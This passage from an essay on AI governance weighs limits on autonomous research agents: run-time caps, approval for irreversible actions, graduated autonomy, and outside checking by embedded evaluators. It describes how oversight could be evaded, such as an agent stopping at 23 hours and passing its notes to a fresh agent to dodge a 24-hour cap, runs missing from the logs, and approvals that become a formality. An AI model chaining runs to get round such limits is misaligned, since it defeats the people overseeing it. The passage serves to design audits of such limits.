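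Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period for new models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law, so that regulation would not lower what incidents cost them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says the new Democratic majority in Congress may improve the chances of a law, though Trump could veto it.

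None of these measures directly caps how long an agent may run or how long a task it may take on.

| Measure | Part of the problem it addresses | State in December 2026 | Closest thing to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Rivals' behaviour | Under way at Anthropic | None |
| White House accord | Cost of incidents, weakly | Signed, voluntary | None |
| EU oversight duty | Cost of incidents | Starts December 2027 | A person must be able to stop the system |
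| Illinois SB 315 | Rivals' behaviour | Audits start in 2028 | None |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Rivals' behaviour | Proposal; Anthropic waits 14 days | Limits what a new model may work on |

A legal cap on run time would also loosen by itself as agents got faster.

### Limits that cost less

A team can also make its limits less burdensome, so that rivals gain less by doing without them. One way is to widen an agent's autonomy as it proves reliable. The agent might start with two-hour runs on one kind of task and move to day-long runs once it has a long enough record of reliable work. If it completes 300 runs without a serious error, the team can be about 95% confident that its serious error rate is below 1%. To be as confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 such runs.

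At 20 runs a day, the first 300 would take 15 days, about as long as Anthropic's wait. The record shouldn't carry over automatically to a new model or a harder kind of task, and the team should narrow the limit again after a failure. The record's reliability depends on the team's checks, since a run with an unnoticed error would count as clean. Graduated autonomy will therefore probably work better for bug fixes than for the fuzzy research questions that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

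Requiring approval only for irreversible actions can save even more time. In Anthropic's February study, 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible. At that rate, the web shop's eighty approval prompts would drop to fewer than one on average. Including half an hour of final review, the job took 150 minutes with per-action approval and 80 without it. One remaining prompt would add less than a minute, so the output ratio would fall from about 1.9 to 1.01.

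In the two-firm example, with a market worth 100, a firm gains by dropping full approval if the limit prevents incidents costing less than about 15. If only irreversible actions need approval, the threshold is about 0.3. The narrower limit prevents less damage, but it would withstand competition about as well even if it prevented only one-fiftieth as much. Deciding which actions are irreversible is difficult, because a team can delete a flawed result from its own files but can't easily recall it once other teams have built on it.

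Batch review saves time by having the agent collect its decisions so that a person can go through them together, perhaps every morning. A team with ten parallel projects loses little, because the agents can work on one project while another waits. But a single project with thirty decisions that each depend on the last would take a month with daily review.

### Checking a limit from outside

A company might promise that no internal research agent will run for more than 24 hours before a person reads its work. Rivals can't easily check this, but an embedded evaluator could. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei, who expects such evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims.

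The evaluator could first check the settings to see whether the system stops agents at 24 hours and who can override that limit. Next, the evaluator would compare the run logs with records of computing use. If agents used 10,000 processor-hours and the logs account for only 9,000, some runs are missing from the logs. A random sample of 300 runs would then have a 95% chance of including at least one violation if 1% of runs broke the rule. The evaluator would also have to follow tasks from one run to the next, because an agent could stop after 23 hours and pass its notes to a new agent that continues the task.

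This would catch a widespread breach much more reliably than a rare one. If one run in 100,000 broke the rule, a sample of 300 runs would have a 0.3% chance of including such a run. Anthropic also has only six evaluators for the roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal platform, or one for every 5,000. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with documents.

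Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture even from these evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Evaluators would have little need for architectural details to check a rule about run time, but a lawyer's memo about a breach could be very important.

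The public will see less than the evaluators do. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The companies also choose their own evaluators, which gives an evaluator some reason to stay on good terms with them.

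Companies could publish some of the evidence. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* quotes Anthropic as saying that any leading developer could regularly publish measures like its own, using a public method. Companies could also usefully publish the share of agent work done in runs of more than 24 hours, though someone outside the company would still have to check it.

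How quickly a rival learns of a breach also matters. In the repeated version of the two-firm example, where the rival noticed a breach within one period, a firm kept its limit if it valued a dollar in the next period at 40 cents or more. If periods are quarters and the rival learns of the breach only from an annual audit, four quarters later, that minimum rises to 80 cents, which most firms would still meet.

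### Developers who stay outside

If one company holds back, a less careful one may take the lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

Amodei replies that good practices spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting them. OpenAI's quick promise to accept evaluators fits that account, although promises are easy to make. thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice just to get hired, which would mislead other companies about its value.

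The objection is weaker for alignment research assistants, because a rival gains few customers when a company slows its own safety research.

Others object to who would set the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, and doubts that the industry should police itself. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam worries instead that officials would hold too much power and that large companies would write the rules to keep smaller ones out.

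Open-weight models are a harder problem because their developers publish the trained model, so anyone can run it and remove the approval prompts, monitoring or waiting period. By common estimates, these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. An agreement among the leading companies might therefore delay unrestricted agents by less than a year, unless it also covered open-weight developers. Anthropic has warned about the misuse of powerful models but says it has never called for a ban on open weights (Willison, 2026). Running thousands of research agents still takes a lot of computing power, which governments could monitor more easily than downloads.

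Even a limit that everyone accepts can become a formality. Approval fatigue had already made many Claude Code prompts a formality, and the same could happen to a whole compliance system. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping a separate policy of its own, and takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". An auditor who counted approvals at the web shop would find all eighty in order, but only planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest for testing reviewers, would show whether the reviewers had read what they approved.
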